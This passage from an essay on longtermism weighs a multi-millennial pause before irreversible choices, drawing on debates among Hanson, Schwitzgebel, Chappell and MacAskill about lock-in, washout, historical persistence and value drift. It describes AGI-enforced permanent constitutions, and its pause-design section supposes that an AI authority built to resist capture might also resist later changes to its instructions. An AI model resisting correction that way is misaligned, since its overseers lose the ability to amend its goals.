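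The most practical reply was that people could allow almost any change and forbid only those that nobody could reverse even in principle. Hanson answered that reversibility depends on the resources required, and that if people ignore those, perhaps nothing except extinction is irreversible. He is right that there is no sharp boundary, but laws often set limits on things that vary by degree, and any sensible limit would forbid sending out ships that nobody can catch.

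### Whether impatient groups would win

A pause could also fail because patience puts people at a disadvantage. In *Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2022) argues that groups who let others make the sacrifices needed for safety will tend to do better than those who make them. A selfish group might use a technology with a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying humanity, and benefit from it for a very long time. One such group would add a risk of only about 1% over ten thousand years, but a hundred would add 63%. Patient groups could try to crush the selfish ones, but this might take something like a war, which has its own dangers.

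Schwitzgebel concludes that selection will probably preserve some short-term self-interest, and that existential risk may therefore stay at 1% per century or more. At that rate, humanity would probably not survive a ten-thousand-year pause and would have practically no chance of surviving a million years.

In *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2022) finds this too pessimistic and suggests two ways humanity might become safe. People could spread across many star systems, so that no single disaster would reach all of them, or a friendly and very powerful AI could watch everybody and prevent serious harm. Schwitzgebel accepted in the discussion that it might be reasonable to put the chance of lasting safety at 1%.

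Neither of Chappell's routes would much help someone who wants to become safe first and make the irreversible decisions later. Settling the stars is one of the main steps that the pause would postpone, and a system that can watch and control everyone could lock in almost anything. A society might manage with less surveillance and control if only a few activities were dangerous and they were easy to detect, as uranium enrichment is now. If anyone could make a deadly virus at home, it would probably need much more intrusive control.

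### How early choices could last

Past rulers could not control the distant future because they died, because they couldn't determine what later generations would value, and because their institutions stopped doing what they wanted. Forethought argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that advanced technology could remove all three obstacles.

The essay summarises a method from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, for making an institution permanent. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can.) A dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand and enforce it. The power makes sure that every police and military machine obeys the constitution. It also stores copies of the AGI in several places. As later versions learn and change, the power reloads the original to check that they still have the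 same aims. Forethought compares this to letting Americans consult the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of the Supreme Court.

Simple error correction could make such a system extremely durable. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted each year, and once a year the majority repairs any copy that disagrees with it. A single copy would almost certainly be corrupted within ten thousand years. With five copies, the original aims would have about a 91% chance of surviving that long, and with nine, about 99.99%. But if every copy misunderstood the constitution in the same way, the repairs would preserve the misunderstanding just as reliably.

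Rulers could also ensure that their successors share their goals. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind onto a computer, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and none of them would have died of old age. People might design their descendants to share their values. A dictator who did this wouldn't need to watch his citizens, because they could never want to rebel. People might even alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religion or politics. A reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a post about the same ideas, thinks that designing new beings and modifying ourselves would make society less stable. That could well be true if many groups with different aims competed using these technologies, but it seems less likely if one group controlled the technologies.

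A world without a single ruler could become fixed too, if territory were much easier to defend than to conquer, as may be true of star systems. The groups that claimed star systems first could then keep them indefinitely, and later distributions of power would depend heavily on how they were first divided.

A system can become permanent without starting out that way. A government that can keep power for ten years may use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty, which Forethought calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such periods would last 10,230 years. If every period had a 10% chance of failure, the government would have a 35% chance of surviving the first ten, but would certainly fall eventually. If the chance of failure started at 10% and halved each period, the government would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever. A council that kept extending a pause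 could become permanent in the same way, even if its members had only ever meant to finish the current period safely.

MacAskill, who wrote the essay, guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, and that most of this reduction will come from events other than human extinction or AI takeover. He isn't confident that any particular one of these events will happen.

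### Whether the effects wash out

Critics reply that the effects of present choices will wash out, meaning that so many later events will interfere that nobody can predict any lasting benefit. Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that we can't be justified in expecting anything we do now to have more than a negligible good influence a billion years from now. For an action to make a difference then, a chain of effects must last the whole time. If the chain had a 50% chance of breaking each century, its chance of lasting a billion years would be less than one in 10^1,000,000. Even if it had only a 1% chance of breaking every million years, its chance of lasting that long would be about 0.004%.

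Schwitzgebel also thinks we can't tell which actions would help. In *Against Longtermism* he suggests that a nuclear war might be good for humanity's long-term survival, because it could delay more dangerous weapons and frighten the survivors into being careful. He thinks the harm to people now and in the next few generations is still reason enough to avoid one. Chappell doubts that people struggling through a nuclear winter would become wiser. He thinks we should expect anything that increases humanity's general abilities to improve the long-run future, unless we have a special reason not to. Schwitzgebel answered that greater abilities are probably why this century is more dangerous than the seventeenth. Ord's estimates of natural and man-made risk support Schwitzgebel on that point, though they don't show that we are equally ignorant about every action.

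MacAskill replies that constant change in the past doesn't mean it will continue forever. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always ends up in one slot. He also criticises people who think that only extinction has lasting effects. If humans died out, he thinks there is a better than even chance that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation, and about an even chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of space. On those figures, the chance that human extinction would leave our region empty is less than about one in four. People who want to prevent extinction for the sake of the far future therefore also have to judge whether human civilisation would be better than its likely replacements.

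Someone who believes that the effects of present actions wash out over time has less reason to fear that a pause will fix the future, but also less reason to expect the pause to last. A pause with a 50% chance of collapsing each century would have about a one in four million chance of lasting 2,200 years. Supporters of a very long pause need safety to persist while almost everything else remains open to change. The mechanisms that Forethought describes could preserve safety, but they would preserve a religion or a ruling family equally well.

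### What history can show

In *Persistence*, a survey of economic research, Voth (2020) concludes that past events can still affect the present after centuries. Differences in countries' average incomes in 1500, for example, explain about 20% of the variation in 1998. The link between income today and early states and farming becomes much stronger when researchers trace where people's ancestors lived instead of looking only at what happened in each place, which suggests that families pass on some of the relevant habits. But there have also been large reversals. The sugar islands of the Caribbean were once among the richest places in the world, and South Korea was poor two generations ago.

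Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how easily such studies can find a connection that isn't there. Neighbouring places tend to resemble one another, so data from 250 towns may contain far less independent information than it seems to. They generated two unrelated patterns across 250 imaginary towns and tested whether one predicted the other. With a common method that ignores this resemblance, 38% of tests gave a statistically significant result, when only about 5% should have. When they reanalysed the main results of 30 published studies with better methods, only two were significant at the usual 5% level, and two more at 10%. Conley and Kelly stress that this doesn't prove the effects are absent, because the data can't settle whether they exist. *Persistence* (2023), a separate review of seven papers, finds moderate evidence that parents transmit effects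 across several generations.

Even if all the original results were right, they would cover only a small part of the time that matters here. If the share of income differences explained by the past fell to a fifth of its previous value every 500 years, it would be about one part in 10^14 after ten thousand years. But these legacies lasted for centuries without tools like those in *AGI and Lock-in* to preserve them, so we can't infer from them how long an institution with such tools would last.

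They also give little reason to think that people can choose their legacy. Voth describes a study which found that Italian cities that governed themselves in the Middle Ages have less cheating in school mathematics exams today. If that connection is real, the effect has lasted remarkably long, but the people who founded those city governments weren't trying to reduce cheating centuries later. To improve the distant future deliberately, people need to predict which effects will last and whether they will be good.

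### Value drift during a pause

Value drift is change in what people care about that doesn't come from good reasons or learning more. A pause could slow it by removing some of its causes. New technologies would disrupt people's ways of life less, and countries that weren't competing for territory or growth would have less reason to adopt whatever values made them strongest. If people lived for thousands of years, each new generation would also have less influence on society as a whole.

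But a long pause also gives small pressures time to have large effects. Ten thousand years is about 333 generations of 30 years. Suppose 1% of people hold a view that leads them to have slightly more children, or to persuade slightly more of other people's children, so that the ratio of believers to everyone else rises by 1% each generation. By the end of the pause, about 22% of people will hold the view, or about 88% if the ratio rises by 2% each generation. The view can spread this way even if the arguments for it are bad. A reader of Hanson's post feared something like this, that the ideas that spread best would dominate a long reflection.

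People could resist this drift in values by controlling what parents teach or how many children they have, but that would require more of the power that made the pause dangerous. Longer lives would help without this control, though they could also slow moral progress. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. If the same is true of morality, people who prevent drift by living forever may also preserve their moral mistakes.

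A shorter pause is a simpler protection because views have less time to spread. If the ratio of believers to non-believers in a view rose by 2% each generation, the share of people who held it would go from 1% to about 1.02% in 30 years, or roughly one generation. A short pause would give less protection with fast-thinking minds if they formed and exchanged opinions as quickly as they thought.

### Ways to design a pause

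A central authority is the most direct way to stop people breaking a pause. If ten independent powers each have a 0.1% chance per century of breaking it, the pause has a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand years. With only one such power, the chance is 90%. But anyone who wants permanent control would have reason to seize a single authority. If the chance of such a person succeeding is 1% per century, the chance of it happening within ten thousand years is 63%. Forethought adds that people who fight their way to that much power are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic.

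Giving the authority to an AI system would protect that authority from ambitious people, if designers could be sure what the system would do. They would also have to decide beforehand how people could change its instructions, because a system built to resist capture might also resist every later change to them.

Many separate communities would avoid a single point of failure and let people compare different ways of living. They would also limit drift, because a view that took over one community might not reach the others. But they couldn't keep a pause going without at least a few shared rules and some way to enforce them. One community could break away to settle the stars, and if communities could grow at the others' expense, the most aggressive would gradually replace the rest.

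Those rules could cover only the steps that are hardest to reverse, which would be far less intrusive than freezing society. But some steps are much easier to forbid than others. One reader who discussed Hanson's post thought nobody could fund Alzheimer's research and also forbid people to live past 120 for the next thousand years, because too many people would want the treatment. The same reader thought people might be able to delay technologies that are expensive to develop and offer individuals no obvious benefit. Sending ships to other galaxies fits that description better than curing ageing does, at least until launching them becomes cheap.

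An expiry date would deal with Hanson's fear of a small group that refuses to let the pause end. If the rules lapse unless people renew them, a small group can block the next extension but can't prolong the pause by itself. However, the pause may end too soon. If renewal is due every 50 years and has a 1% chance of failing each time, the pause has a 64% chance of lasting 2,200 years and a 13% chance of lasting 10,000. That may be acceptable, since 2,200 years was about the best length in the earlier model if reflection halves the remaining shortfall every century and the pause adds no risk. People would still need plenty of warning before the rules lapsed, or every group would start preparing to race. They would also have to stop whoever ran the pause from using one term to guarantee the next. Countries could have AI systems enforce the expiry date along with the rest of a treaty, but they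 would need a way to verify what those systems were built to do.

Governments have already agreed to a few narrow delays of this kind. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans new territorial claims while it is in force, without deciding whether existing claims are valid. A later agreement bans mining there, and from 2048 any voting country can call a conference to review it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prevents countries from claiming the Moon or any other body in space, but any country can withdraw with a year's notice. The treaty is also ambiguous about private companies, and in 2015 the United States passed a law letting its citizens own what they mine in space. Governments accepted both treaties when hardly anyone could have profited from the territory they covered. Agreement will probably be harder to reach and keep once somebody is ready to launch.
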